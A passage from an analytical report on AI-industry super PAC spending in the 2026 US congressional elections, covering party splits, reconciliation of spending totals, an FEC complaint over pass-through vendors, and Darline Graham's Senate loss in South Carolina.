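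They kept targeting him even after he became more critical of data centers and sponsored the Ratepayer Protection Act. In late October he trailed Brown by 2.6 points in the polling average Newsweek cited.

### The party split depends on the pool

Republicans had 63% of the money in Newsweek's pro-AI pool:

$18.5 million ÷ ($18.5 million + $11 million) = 62.7%

The percentage changes a good deal depending on which races are included.

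| Pool | Republicans | Democrats | Republican share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsweek's pro-AI spending | $18.5 million | $11 million | 63% |
| Without Graham | $14 million | $11 million | 56% |
| Without Graham or Jackson | $14 million | $9.6 million | 59% |
| With the attacks on Bores | $18.5 million | $19.1 million | 49% |

Graham accounts for $4.5 million of the $7.5 million gap between the parties. Without her, Republicans have $14 million of $25 million, or 56%. They had the same share of the Leading the Future network's support in early July, before she entered politics, according to Citation Needed's figures, so her race explains almost all of the network's stronger Republican lean in the fall.

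The spending between those dates follows the same pattern. Support for Republicans rose by about $9.2 million, from $9.3 million to $18.5 million, while support for Democrats rose by about $3.8 million. Almost half of the Republican increase was for Graham. Without that spending, support for Republicans rose by $4.7 million, or 55% of the remaining increase across both parties.

The 63% Republican share depends heavily on a single decision, made late in the campaign, about a seat that Republicans had not expected to have to defend. Leaving out Graham lowers the share to 56%, but that isn't the true party split, because the groups did spend $4.5 million to elect her. It is also slightly unfair to remove the Republican with the most spending and keep the Democrat with the most, Jackson. Removing both gives 59%.

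Adding the $8.1 million that Think Big had spent against Bores by June brings the total to $37.6 million, of which 49% is spending on Republican candidates. It would be misleading to conclude from this that the pro-AI groups treated the parties almost equally, or that they spent more "on Democrats", because attacking a Democrat in a Democratic primary helps no Republican.

The same $8.1 million would have a different meaning in a general election. If Think Big had spent it against a Democrat who faced a strong Republican, it would be reasonable to count it as help for Republicans. Their share would then be:

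($18.5 million + $8.1 million) ÷ $37.6 million = 70.7%

The same amount of opposition spending could therefore produce a figure of 49% or 71%, depending on how one counts it and whom it helped. It is better to count only spending in support of candidates, as it was in July, and Newsweek's 63% is sound on that basis. Citation Needed's figures for early December give 64%.

### Why other totals are so different

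Other counts of AI spending in 2026 produced much larger totals than Newsweek's $29 million, and those totals also differ from one another. Some come from Tech Influence Watch, Molly White's database of political spending, which belongs to Citation Needed. Jenkins (2026) used the database in August in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, and Stan used it just after the election. Citation Needed's *Beneficiaries* measures what the AI industry gave to politicians and committees, rather than what super PACs spent. Business Insider made its own count in July.

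| Count | Date in 2026 | Total | Groups and scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* | 22 June | $47.1 million | Both networks and Meta's committees, including state races |
| Business Insider | 26 July | $65 million | Both sides, evidently beyond the two main networks |
| Jenkins | 16 August | $55.5 million | AI-focused PACs on both sides, federal races |
| Sledge | 29 October | $50.7 million | The two networks, primaries only |
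| Rouhandeh | 30 October | Over $29 million | Pro-AI groups, apparently without the Bores race |
| Rouhandeh | 30 October | $21 million | AI-skeptic groups, apparently without the Bores race |
| Stan | 5 November | $79 million | AI super PACs on both sides, 68 House and Senate seats |
| White | 13 November | $250 million | AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together |
| Citation Needed | Undated | $207 million | Gifts from AI industry sources to 851 federal recipients |

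Newsweek and Sledge counted different spending, so it is a coincidence that Newsweek's two totals add up to about $50 million, close to Sledge's $50.7 million. Sledge counted only the two main networks' spending in primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Bores. Newsweek appears to have left Bores out, but it counted the general election and other skeptic groups.

Sledge's figure fits better with Citation Needed's. By 26 October the Leading the Future network had spent $7.4 million on the general election, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis, which also supplies the $1.1 million for Public First. Adding these sums to the primary total gives:

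$50.7 million + $7.4 million + $1.1 million = $59.2 million

Citation Needed counted $37.6 million for Leading the Future in early December and $23.3 million for Public First on 22 October, or $60.9 million together. Newsweek and Citation Needed used different dates and removed duplicate filings in different ways, so a gap of less than $2 million between their totals is small.

It is also possible to get most of the way from Newsweek's totals to the $79 million. The missing Bores money was $8.1 million against him and between $13.2 million and $15 million for him:

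$29.5 million + $21 million + $8.1 million + $13.2 million = $71.8 million

Using $15 million for the last item gives $73.6 million. The remaining $5 million to $7 million could be spending in the final days, or money from groups that Tech Influence Watch counted and Newsweek did not. For example, several groups outside the two networks had spent more than $4 million to elect Bores.

The two Tech Influence Watch totals are consistent too. AI groups could easily have spent another $23.5 million between mid-August and early November, since primaries were still under way in August and the general election followed. Business Insider's $65 million is harder to reconcile with these totals because it is earlier than the $55.5 million but larger. It must include more groups or other kinds of spending, perhaps in state races.

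Cryptocurrency groups account for most of the $250 million. White put crypto's midterm spending at $170 million, and adding the $79 million for AI gives $249 million. Using the combined figure for AI alone would overstate AI spending by a factor of more than three.

The $207 million should not be added to any of the other totals, because some money would be counted twice. It includes $75.1 million given to Leading the Future, whose party arms spent part of that on candidates. It also includes $42 million for President Trump and $23.8 million for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC. These sums show how much the AI industry put into politics, but not how much it spent on congressional races.

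Graham's total also depends on which spending is counted. Bot Mutiny reported that 31% of Leading the Future's $7.4 million in general election spending went to competitive races, and that hers was the only one. That comes to about $2.3 million by 26 October, roughly half of what Newsweek reported four days later. The smaller figure excludes American Mission's spending on her runoff in August, and may also exclude Building the Future's $2.51 million.

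### The Delaware firms and other gaps in the filings

Even a perfect count of independent expenditures would not show who did most of the work they paid for. By late October, Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Sledge's reporting. American Mission had paid $17.4 million since December to Summit Ridge Media Group, the firm named in its reports on Kevin Hern. Think Big had paid $21.3 million to Lantern Production Consultants. Sledge's total for the Bores race is also $21.3 million, but the payments to Lantern cover all of Think Big's work with the firm.

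Campaign Legal Center (2026) described the arrangement in the complaint it filed with the FEC on 5 May. By then, Think Big had spent $6.7 million, 96.8% of it to Lantern, and American Mission had spent $4.4 million, about 94% of it through Summit Ridge. Lantern and Summit Ridge were both formed on 30 October 2025, about a month before American Mission began buying advertisements. Both used mail centers in Nevada as their addresses, and neither had a website.

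Summit Ridge had no other federal political committee as a client. The Campaign Legal Center found only one other political client, American Mission Florida, a state committee that supported Byron Donalds for governor and was funded entirely by Leading the Future. American Mission reported paying the firm for television and digital advertising, text messages, consulting, website services and banking fees.

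The legal dispute is about whether these firms are real vendors. Federal law requires a super PAC to disclose whom it pays. If Summit Ridge is an ordinary media company, American Mission can argue that naming it is enough. The Campaign Legal Center argues that if the firm is only an extension of the super PAC and passes its money to others, American Mission must name the businesses that ultimately receive the money.

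The evidence for the complaint is circumstantial but fairly strong. A real agency could offer many services and subcontract some of them, but two such agencies are much less likely to start on the same day, work from mail centers and depend almost entirely on the same political network. The banking fees are also hard to explain as the work of a media company. None of this proves that the firms did nothing themselves, and Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reported the charges as allegations.

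Shanna Ports of the Campaign Legal Center suggested that some vendors may not want their names in FEC reports because of whom they were working for. Without those names, the public loses a way to check how independent the spending is. The reports won't show whether a super PAC and a candidate it supports hired the same consultant, who could have shared one client's plans with the other.

A payment to Summit Ridge for Graham still appears in her total, so the arrangement does not undermine the party split. But the two firms' receipts are larger than the candidate totals. Together they had received $38.7 million by late October, $3.7 million more than the $35 million in independent expenditures that Citation Needed recorded for American Mission and Think Big as late as early December. The extra money probably paid for consulting, websites and other general costs, although duplicate filings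 could account for some of it.

Some of the networks' other political work is not attributed to any candidate. Build American AI, the Leading the Future nonprofit, paid lifestyle influencers to promote the US AI industry, according to a Wired report cited in the complaint. Those payments could shape how voters think about AI without supporting a particular candidate. On the other side, Public First backed Marsha Blackburn for governor of Tennessee with a six-figure issue advertisement. Newsweek would have excluded that spending both because it was issue advertising and because she was not running for Congress.

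Leading the Future did not respond to Sledge's request for comment on the Delaware firms, but it had earlier told Wired that its tactics were legal. The FEC had too few commissioners to act on complaints, so the Campaign Legal Center's complaint was still pending on election day.

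## Why Republican candidates received more: the explanations tested

Republicans received 63% of the pro-AI money that Newsweek counted at the end of October. The groups may have agreed with Republicans more often, defended Republican allies in trouble, backed whoever seemed likely to win, or wanted access to the party in power. Republicans' larger share may also have come mostly from one expensive race. Several of these explanations can be true at once, but each implies a different pattern of spending.

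### Policy agreement

Brian Roberts, the political scientist in Texas, thought the pro-AI groups wanted to elect people who already agreed with them. If Republicans agree with the industry more often than Democrats do, they would get more money even if nobody meant to favor their party.

In September Newsweek published AI Policy Scores for members of Congress, from one (skeptic) to five (booster). It scored 537 members on subjects such as regulation, jobs, safety and national security, using their votes, sponsored bills and public statements, according to the news digest *Newsweek Maps Congress on AI as Putin Aide Warns on Trade* (2026). On data centers, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97, Rouhandeh reported.

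The parties were much closer on national security, where Democrats averaged 3.9 and Republicans 4.4, than on data centers, where they differed by 1.67 points.

Whether other surveys of Congress found a party divide on AI also depended on what they measured. NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, sorted 256 members by how positively they viewed AI and found a striking party divide, though its reporter called the method "inherently subjective". *What Washington Says About AGI* used language models to score members' statements on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. It found that few members took the idea seriously in public, and those who did were not concentrated in either party.

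Leading the Future cared most about federal preemption of state AI laws, which data center scores do not measure. The industry consistently demanded a single national framework, arguing that 50 sets of state rules would slow development and help China, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). Trump also wanted a national framework and urged Congress to override state AI laws.

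Republicans in Congress were divided on banning state AI laws. In 2025, 215 House Republicans voted for the budget bill that included the ban, according to Center for American Progress Action, a liberal advocacy group. That vote is weak evidence of their views on AI, because the bill also contained much of Trump's tax and spending program. Every senator except Thom Tillis of North Carolina later voted to remove the ban, the Brennan Center noted. That December, Republicans dropped a similar ban from the annual defense bill, even though Senator Ted Cruz and Representative Brett Guthrie supported the idea, according to Beecher Local's *Debate over AI heats up as GOP scraps moratorium* (2025).

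The White House sent Congress its own AI plan in March 2026, but Republicans still disagreed about AI's effects on voters and children (Axios, *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift*, 2026). They were also split over data centers. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri sponsored a bill to protect electricity customers from the cost of data centers (Davidson and Portuondo, *Trump wants to move on data centers. Not so much Congress*, 2026). A month later, some Republicans resisted a push to speed up AI infrastructure (Washington Examiner, *Republican AI push hits internal resistance over data centers*, 2026).

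If the groups chose candidates by policy, Leading the Future should have leaned mildly Republican, because it wanted national rules, which had supporters and opponents in both parties. Building the Future should have leaned heavily Republican, because it wanted data centers. The spending roughly matched this. Leading the Future's network gave Republicans 56% of its support up to early July, and Building the Future spent all its federal money on one Republican, though a single candidate is weak evidence of how a group chooses.

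The scores of individual politicians fit the policy explanation better than their parties do. Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, had an overall score of 3.4 and received more than $1 million in support. Jon Husted, the Ohio Republican, scored 3.2 on data centers and apparently received nothing from the Leading the Future network. The two scores may not be strictly comparable, and many of the candidates the network supported had no score because they were not in Congress. Graham had no score either, so the scorecard cannot explain the largest sum. Her statement that the country needed data centers is better evidence that she agreed with the groups.

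### Allies in danger

Rouhandeh's article attributed Graham's $4.5 million to "an industry desperate to maintain allies in an increasingly hostile climate", not to a wish to reward outstanding support.

Graham's race fits well with the explanation that pro-AI spending was meant to defend allies. She supported data centers when other Republicans were avoiding them, and most of the $4.5 million came in October, as her seat became harder to hold. But if defending allies had been the general strategy, other Republicans in close races should have received similar help.

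Several Senate races were competitive. The Cook Political Report, a nonpartisan election forecaster, moved Husted's seat from Lean Republican to Toss Up, according to The Daily Signal's *4 Senate Race Predictions Shift in Political Forecast*. Axios' *GOP's Senate map gets shakier as Texas, Iowa become toss-ups* (2026) reported that Cook did the same for the Texas and Iowa Senate races in August. Yet Graham's was the only competitive general election race in which the Leading the Future network had spent money by 26 October, according to Bot Mutiny. The network had therefore made no independent expenditures for Husted, even though the Republican Senate committee had warned AI companies about the consequences of his defeat.

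The network could have afforded to help him. It reported $34 million in cash in its most recent filings before the election, more than seven times what pro-AI groups spent on Graham.

The super PAC might have defended Graham and not Husted for two reasons. Cryptocurrency groups were already spending $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate, so another $4.5 million would have added only 7%. The same sum mattered much more in South Carolina, where Graham's own campaign had raised less than $2 million. Husted had also become a less dependable ally, since he now wanted data centers to pay for the grid upgrades they needed.

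Some help for Husted may also be missing from the count. Build American AI, the network's nonprofit, chose Ohio as one of the first three states for its data center campaign. Advertisements that made data centers more popular there could have helped him without mentioning the election. Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, a spokesman for the rival Public First network, told The Intercept that Leading the Future was "going dark", which is plausible given the nonprofit's $50 million. He also said that its biggest backers were "walking away", which is doubtful because Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz were also backing Building the Future.

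Even if all the money spent on Graham was meant to rescue an ally, it was only 24% of the $18.5 million spent on Republicans. Much of the rest went to primaries in safe Republican seats, which the party did not need help to hold.

### Likely winners

The pro-AI groups may have preferred candidates who were going to win. Sledge compared FEC records with independent race ratings and found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The spending total includes primaries and covers both main networks, including Public First.

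The networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries and $8.5 million on the general election, according to The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026). Five percent of the total is about $3 million:

5% × ($50.7 million + $8.5 million) = $2.96 million

Most of that was the roughly $2.3 million that Leading the Future had spent by 26 October to support Graham in the general election. The remaining $700,000 or so was probably part of the $1.1 million that Public First had just begun to spend. The measure of which races were competitive came from FiftyPlusOne, an election analytics site.

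Sledge also found that the networks spent most of their primary money on races where the outcome was in doubt, so they were not avoiding close contests in general. They were willing to take a side between two Republicans or two Democrats, but rarely between a Republican and a Democrat.

Fox News described three such primaries in the spring. Leading the Future promised $1.5 million for Jim Kingston in Georgia, Aaron Flint in Montana and Chris McGowan in Iowa. All three were running in reliably Republican districts but faced primary challengers, so outside money might decide which Republican went to Congress.

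Sledge said the aim might be to buy "a few friends in Congress", since a few members can be enough to stop regulation. But states can keep passing AI laws if Congress does nothing, so Leading the Future also needs enough votes in Congress to pass a law that overrides them. Spending in primaries suits that aim because it can win allies in both parties without helping either one take a seat from the other.

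Public hostility probably mattered too. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a watchdog group, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people despised data centers and AI. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that wants tougher AI rules, commissioned a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. About three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC had helped that candidate. The result probably exaggerates the effect, because few voters know who paid for an advertisement, but it was still a good reason to stay out of close races.

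Graham was not in a close race when the spending on her started, so it is less of an exception than it looks. Early in 2026, Cook and Inside Elections rated the South Carolina seat Solid Republican, and Sabato's Crystal Ball rated it Safe Republican, according to Ballotpedia's *United States Senate election in South Carolina, 2026*. After Trump endorsed her in July, she was widely seen as the early favorite for the nomination, according to Ellis Insight (2026). By the time she won the runoff on 25 August, American Mission had probably spent about $500,000 supporting her.

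*Cook nudges three Senate races toward Democrats* (Rothschild, 2026) reported that Cook first moved the seat toward Democrats on 23 September. That move must have been from Solid to Likely Republican, because Cook moved the seat again on 20 October, from Likely to Lean Republican. Cook gave candidate quality as a reason for the second move, according to Political Wire's *Candidate Quality Shifts the Senate Map* (2026).

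American Mission had spent about $1.2 million for Graham by 8 October, when Cook still considered her likely to win. It spent another $2.9 million to $3.3 million over the next three weeks. This pattern is consistent with the group backing a favorite at first and later trying to rescue an ally.

The 5% figure therefore depends on when the race was rated. If Sledge had used Cook's rating from early October and counted only Lean and Toss Up races as contested, Leading the Future's share of the contested spending would have been zero. Including later spending raises the share to about 8% if about $4 million of the $4.5 million Newsweek reported was for the general election. Either way, AI super PACs put very little into the races that would decide which party controlled Congress.

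A preference for winners explains why the groups chose safe seats, but not why they favored Republicans, since both parties have safe seats. Forecasters were also moving races toward Democrats that fall, including 11 House races that Sabato's Crystal Ball moved on 29 September. A group that wanted only to back winners should have shifted its spending toward Democrats, but pro-AI money moved toward Republicans.

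### Access to the party in power

Republicans controlled the White House and both houses of Congress in 2026, so the groups may have been paying for access to decision-makers. Campaign Legal Center argues that the industry began with Trump in late 2024, gained influence over his administration's policy, and then turned to Congress. But it says in its study that the industry supported helpful candidates for Congress "regardless of political affiliation".

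Among Republicans, Leading the Future's super PACs mostly supported candidates seeking seats they did not already hold. A group that wanted immediate access would instead support Republicans who already had power, especially party leaders and committee chairs. Chris Gober was running for retiring congressman Michael McCaul's seat, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. Kingston wanted the seat that Buddy Carter was leaving to run for the Senate. Andy Barr, Kevin Hern and Barry Moore were already in the House but were running for the Senate, where they would have less seniority.

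The Democrats the network supported included more incumbents, such as Torres, Robert Menendez and Joseph Morelle. One would expect the opposite from a group trying to please the majority's current leaders. The network may have wanted later access to Republicans who would remember its help in winning their first primary. That would be a slower and less certain way to influence the AI bills Congress was writing in 2026.

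Republican leaders also received AI industry money in another form. Citation Needed lists $221,000 for Tom Emmer, the House majority whip, $138,000 for Lisa McClain, who chairs the House Republican Conference, and about $110,000 each for Speaker Mike Johnson and Majority Leader Steve Scalise. Guthrie received $115,533. *Trump AI directive could spur congressional action on data centers* (Davidson, 2026) reports that he chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee and had promised action on AI and data centers. These sums are much smaller than the super PACs' advertising budgets, but the recipients were already in a position to advance or block a bill.

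Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* cites an October 2025 NBC News report that the White House was unhappy with industry donations to Leading the Future, which also supported Democrats. In March 2026, Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, announced a new group, Innovation Council Action, with a claimed $100 million to promote Trump's AI agenda. Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign* described the group as an attempt to placate Trump's allies. Almost three months after the announcement, Transformer found no election spending by the group in federal or state records.

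Leading the Future kept supporting Democrats despite the White House's displeasure. Pro-AI support for them rose by almost $4 million between early July and the end of October. If the displeasure affected the network at all, it most likely did so in South Carolina, where Graham was Trump's own choice. American Mission apparently began helping her only after he endorsed her.

The network's attack spending is better evidence that it wanted to stay on good terms with Republicans. It spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a Democrat who had written a state AI law, and nothing against any Republican, although some had opposed preemption. But Bores was its only target, and some Republicans who had resisted the industry, including Hawley, were not running in 2026.

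Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that served as the network's model, also supported friendly candidates in both parties while attacking prominent Democrats. In 2024 it attacked Katie Porter in a race that another Democrat was likely to win, as was the case with the attack on Bores. But its campaign against Sherrod Brown that year helped a Republican, Bernie Moreno, take a Democratic Senate seat. Leading the Future copied Fairshake's support for both parties and its attacks in primaries, but did not try to flip a seat from one party to the other.

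### One late, large race

Leading the Future says it chooses candidates for their views on AI, not their party. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that the group's stated mission is to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or let China gain superiority in AI, and to oppose the people who support those policies. According to NOTUS, the group had previously said it would support Republicans and Democrats committed to a national framework. Zac Moffatt, one of its leaders, told Fox News that it wanted "pro-innovation candidates" who saw the need for such a framework.

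This account is hard to disprove because the network decides who counts as pro-innovation, but it fits how the network operated for most of the year. The network's two party arms received equal funding in the first half of 2026. Outside Graham's race, its lean toward Republicans was mild and hardly changed between July and the end of October.

Her race then raised the Republican share of the whole pool from 56% to 63%. The network usually spent $1 million or less on a Republican. If pro-AI groups had spent $1 million on Graham, the Republican share would have been:

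($18.5 million − $3.5 million) ÷ ($29.5 million − $3.5 million) = 57.7%

This shows where the extra lean came from, but not why anyone spent $4.5 million on Graham. The best explanation is that she was an ally on data centers, the issue that divided the parties most, and American Mission had already invested in her as a favorite when she was suddenly in danger of losing a state that Trump had won by 18 points (Silverman and Frank, *Annie Andrews Beats Darline Graham, Delivering South Carolina Shock*). If she had remained safe, the groups would probably have spent far less on her, and the party split would have looked much as it did in July.

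The milder lean toward Republicans that remains may have more than one cause. Open seats in safe Republican districts gave the network chances to help newcomers such as Kingston and Gober. Some sympathy with Republicans on policy would also produce such a lean.

### The industry's money outside the count

Newsweek's pool covers pro-AI groups' spending on candidates for Congress. The AI industry also gave money to Trump and to the parties, and those gifts leaned further toward Republicans. The table's figures for industry gifts are sums of entries in Citation Needed's list of recipients. The party row includes each party's committees, its joint fundraising committees and the main super PACs that support its candidates for Congress.

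| Pool | Republican side | Democratic side | Republican share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-AI groups' spending on candidates for Congress, from Rouhandeh | $18.5 million | $11 million | 63% |
| Industry gifts to party committees and allied super PACs | $13.3 million | $3.6 million | 79% |
| Industry gifts to the 17 congressional politicians who received over $106,000 | $1.98 million | $0.54 million | 79% |
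| The party row plus industry gifts to Trump | $55.3 million | $3.6 million | 94% |

The party row may count some dollars twice, because joint fundraising committees pass the money they collect to other committees. Grow the Majority, which Johnson leads, accounts for $3.9 million on the Republican side. Without it and the one Democratic joint committee in the list, Republicans still have nearly three-quarters of the money.

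The gifts are also weaker evidence about AI policy than the super PACs' spending, because Citation Needed's industry sources include companies such as Microsoft, Palantir and Anduril, which also have interests in taxes and government contracts. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Embraces Trump* gives a much larger figure, at least $653 million from big technology companies to win favor with Trump and Republicans. That figure includes money from companies such as SpaceX and Tesla, whose interests go well beyond AI, so it does not belong in the comparison.

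Trump's $42 million makes the largest difference, and more than half of it probably came from one couple. Greg and Anna Brockman gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., Trump's super PAC, and $25 million to Leading the Future in the fall of 2025, according to NOTUS's *A New Generation of MAGA Megadonors Is Emerging*. Bloomberg's *Schwarzman, OpenAI’s Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026) lists the MAGA Inc. gift under Greg Brockman alone. Before September 2025, his largest federal contribution was $2,700 to Hillary Clinton in 2016, so his company's interests are a more likely motive than loyalty to the Republican Party.

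Other gifts from OpenAI's leadership follow the same pattern. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and another company he co-founded, Tools for Humanity, gave $5 million to MAGA Inc. a week before the inauguration. The Brennan Center reported that in 2025 Altman also gave the legal maximum to several Republican members of Congress who had helped the industry, including Tillis.

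The desire for access explains these gifts much better than it explains the super PACs' spending. Money meant to win the president's favor goes entirely to the Republican side. A law that overrides state AI rules needs votes from both parties in the Senate, so a network built to pass one has reason to support Democrats too. The Brockmans gave $25 million to each effort. Even if Leading the Future had divided its share equally between the parties, three-quarters of the Brockmans' $50 million would have gone to the Republican side.

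Some of that money may also have helped Graham without appearing in Newsweek's total. The Brockmans gave MAGA Inc. $25 million, about a quarter of what it raised in the second half of 2025, and the group spent almost $828,000 on her runoff in August.

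## November and December 2026: Graham's defeat and the final accounts

Annie Andrews beat Darline Graham by 51.1% to 46.7% on 3 November (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). The state certified its results on 11 November (The Sumter Item, *State Election Commission certifies 2026 Statewide General Election*). More than 2 million people, over 59% of those registered, voted in a midterm that Schechter (2026) called record-breaking in *South Carolina voters flip Senate, congressional and SC House seats*.

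According to *Annie Andrews' Upset Win* (Folks, 2026), no Democrat had won a statewide election in South Carolina since 2006, or a US Senate race there since Fritz Hollings in 1998. The Senate race came eighth on the ballot, and Republicans won all seven statewide offices listed before it. Andrews received 15,260 more votes than Kamala Harris had in the 2024 presidential election, although 511,569 fewer people voted in 2026.

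Andrews won by 4.4 points, or about 88,000 votes. Each voter who switched would have cut that lead by two, so Graham would have won if about 44,000 of Andrews's supporters had voted for her instead.

### The final sum spent for Graham

Pro-AI groups spent $4,801,981 to elect Graham, all of it through American Mission and Building the Future, according to the Tech Influence Watch figures that Sataua used. Citation Needed had listed $2,291,378 for her by 21 October, before it counted anything from Building the Future. The difference is:

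$4,801,981 − $2,291,378 = $2,510,603

This matches the $2.51 million that Transformer's tracker listed for Building the Future, so American Mission most likely spent $2.29 million on her. The October figure now seems not to have included cryptocurrency money from Fellowship PAC. About $3.6 million, or three-quarters of the final total, came after 8 October.

Two higher figures probably include the $374,286 that American Mission spent on her brother, Lindsey Graham. Gioino (2026), in *In Democrats' second Senate flip of the night*, put American Mission's spending for Darline Graham at about $2.7 million, and Citation Needed's total for her in early December was $5.2 million. Adding his money gives almost exactly those amounts:

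$2,291,378 + $374,286 = $2,665,664

$4,801,981 + $374,286 = $5,176,267

*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), published the morning after the election, gave a lower figure of nearly $4.1 million. Newsweek had already counted $4.5 million five days earlier, so White's number was probably out of date.

The best total for spending on Darline Graham alone is $4.8 million, $300,000 more than Newsweek reported. It may rise slightly when the post-general reports, due on 3 December, add any advertising that first ran in the last two days of the campaign. Those reports must also list anyone who gave Building the Future more than $200 after September.

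### How much of the swing was Graham's own

Some of the swing against Graham affected every Republican in the state, and some was specific to her race. Comparing her result with that of Alan Wilson, the Republican who won the governorship on the same day, roughly separates the two.

Graham ran about 100,000 votes behind Wilson, and Andrews ran 4 points ahead of the Democratic candidate for governor, according to Raw Story's *Dem's stealth campaign pays off to deliver 'Waterloo moment for Trump'* (2026), summarizing Semafor's reporting. With about 2 million voters, 100,000 votes is 5 points. Adding Andrews's 4 points makes Graham's margin about 9 points worse than Wilson's, and the table uses this gap to estimate Wilson's margin. The two earlier results come from Silverman and Frank.

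| Republican candidate | Election | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | President, 2024 | Won by 17.9 points |
| Lindsey Graham | Senate, 2020 | Won by 10.3 points |
| Alan Wilson | Governor, 2026 | Won by about 4.6 points |
| Darline Graham | Senate, 2026 | Lost by 4.4 points |

Graham did 22.3 points worse than Trump had two years earlier. Wilson's result suggests that about 13 of those points came from a bad year for Republicans, and the other 9 from the two Senate candidates and their campaigns. Graham lost because of both. A Republican as popular as Wilson would have held the seat in 2026, and Graham would probably have held it by about 9 points in a year like 2024.

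The split is only approximate, since Wilson had his own strengths and weaknesses. But the national results also point to a very bad year for Republicans. Democrats took at least seven other Republican Senate seats, in North Carolina, Ohio, Iowa, Texas, Maine, Kansas and Mississippi. Scott Colom became the first Democrat to represent Mississippi in the Senate since 1989 (Rouhandeh, 2026, *Why South Carolina's 'unique' coalition is the Democratic template for 2028*).

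Rouhandeh attributed much of the Democratic vote in South Carolina to Trump's low approval ratings, a well-organized state party and strong turnout among Black voters. The Supreme Court had weakened the Voting Rights Act earlier in 2026, and several Republican states then moved to redraw majority-Black districts, which made the election seem especially urgent. These causes would have helped Democrats in every race on the ballot.

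### Inexperience, the primary and Andrews's money

Graham's candidacy is the most obvious explanation for the remaining 9 points. One man who voted for both Wilson and Andrews said in WSOC-TV's *Split-ticket voting emerges as key factor in South Carolina's historic Senate race* (2026) that Graham was the main reason he supported a Democrat in a statewide election for the first time. Gioino reported that many Republicans resented that she had gained the seat through her family and Trump. Trump had lobbied the governor to appoint her before he endorsed her.

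The nomination fight made this worse. She won the runoff by less than 5 points, and some Republicans then organized a write-in campaign for the man she had beaten, Ralph Norman. The write-in campaign could not have cost her the seat by itself. All the votes for anyone other than the two main candidates came to 2.2%:

100% − 51.1% − 46.7% = 2.2%

If every one of those voters had chosen Graham, she would have had 48.9%, still behind Andrews.

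Republicans who crossed over to Andrews hurt Graham more. Exit polls found that one in ten 2024 Trump voters voted for Andrews, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Political Wire's *Annie Andrews' Path to Unlikely Red-State Senator* (2026). Even if only half of 2026 voters had backed Trump in 2024, that would be about 100,000 people, more than twice the 44,000 whose votes would have changed the result.

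Andrews had worked to win over independents and Republicans. She held town halls aimed at them and rarely campaigned with national Democrats. Former governors David Beasley, a Republican, and Jim Hodges, a Democrat, made an advertisement for her together. Another advertisement featured her Republican father and addressed people who had been loyal to Lindsey Graham.

Andrews also had far more money. Her campaign raised over $25 million, compared with roughly $2 million for Graham's, Raw Story reported. When Graham won the nomination in late August, Andrews began more than $5 million of advertising and had little competition on the air. Her campaign's poll of 5 October showed her 3 points ahead, and the campaign kept the result secret so that national Republicans would not send Graham help.

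Andrews had a large financial advantage even after counting the pro-AI groups' $4.8 million, and each dollar Andrews's campaign spent on television bought more time. Federal law lets candidates buy television time at a station's lowest rate in the 60 days before a general election, but super PACs have to pay whatever the station charges. Other outside groups also spent heavily for Graham, so the full gap in advertising was smaller than the gap between the two campaigns.

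It is hard to say how much of Andrews's lead came from her spending. She was running against an inexperienced opponent in a very good year for Democrats, and donors give more to candidates who seem to have a chance. But her early advertising probably mattered more than the same amount would have in October, because many voters did not yet know either candidate.

### Whether data centers cost her the seat

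Data centers could explain some of the gap between Graham and Wilson, but the evidence is weak. Rouhandeh, who had emphasized the issue in October, did not mention it three weeks later when he explained why Andrews won.

Andrews's staff also gave other reasons for her victory. Ryan Barto, her communications director, said that she had run "as a mom and a pediatrician". Raw Story reported that the campaign attributed its victory to money, timing, Republican outreach and Black turnout. The campaign had built a website around the data center attack, so it had good reason to credit the attack if it thought the attack had won the race. On election night CBS News said her campaign was about health care, affordability and corruption in Washington. Corruption could include the super PAC money, which suited Andrews's argument that Graham owed her seat to powerful people.

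The county results at first seem to support the data center explanation. Folks, citing a memo by the strategist Wyeth Ruthven, lists 12 counties that Andrews flipped. They include Colleton, where a developer had proposed a one-gigawatt data center, and Clarendon, which had passed a moratorium. Neither had voted Democratic in more than a decade.

But both results are about what one would expect without a data center dispute. Colleton had voted for Trump by almost 20 points, and the statewide swing of 22.3 points was enough to flip it. In Clarendon, the Democratic candidate for governor lost by only 10 votes, according to The Sumter Item's *Andrews carries tri-county into historic Senate win* (2026). Andrews ran 4 points ahead of him statewide, so she would probably have carried the county anyway.

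Spartanburg County, the site of the largest disputed project, is not among the 12, though it may still have swung further than the state as a whole. A better test would compare the swing in precincts near proposed sites with the swing in similar precincts elsewhere, using the vote for governor to allow for the bad year.

Data centers may have lost Graham a point or two, because most Republicans opposed having one nearby and she had defended them clearly. To decide the race alone, they would have had to lose her 4.4 points, about half the gap between her and Wilson. That is too much to attribute to data centers when her inexperience, the primary, Trump's involvement and Andrews's campaign also contributed to the gap.

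### How much late advertising can do

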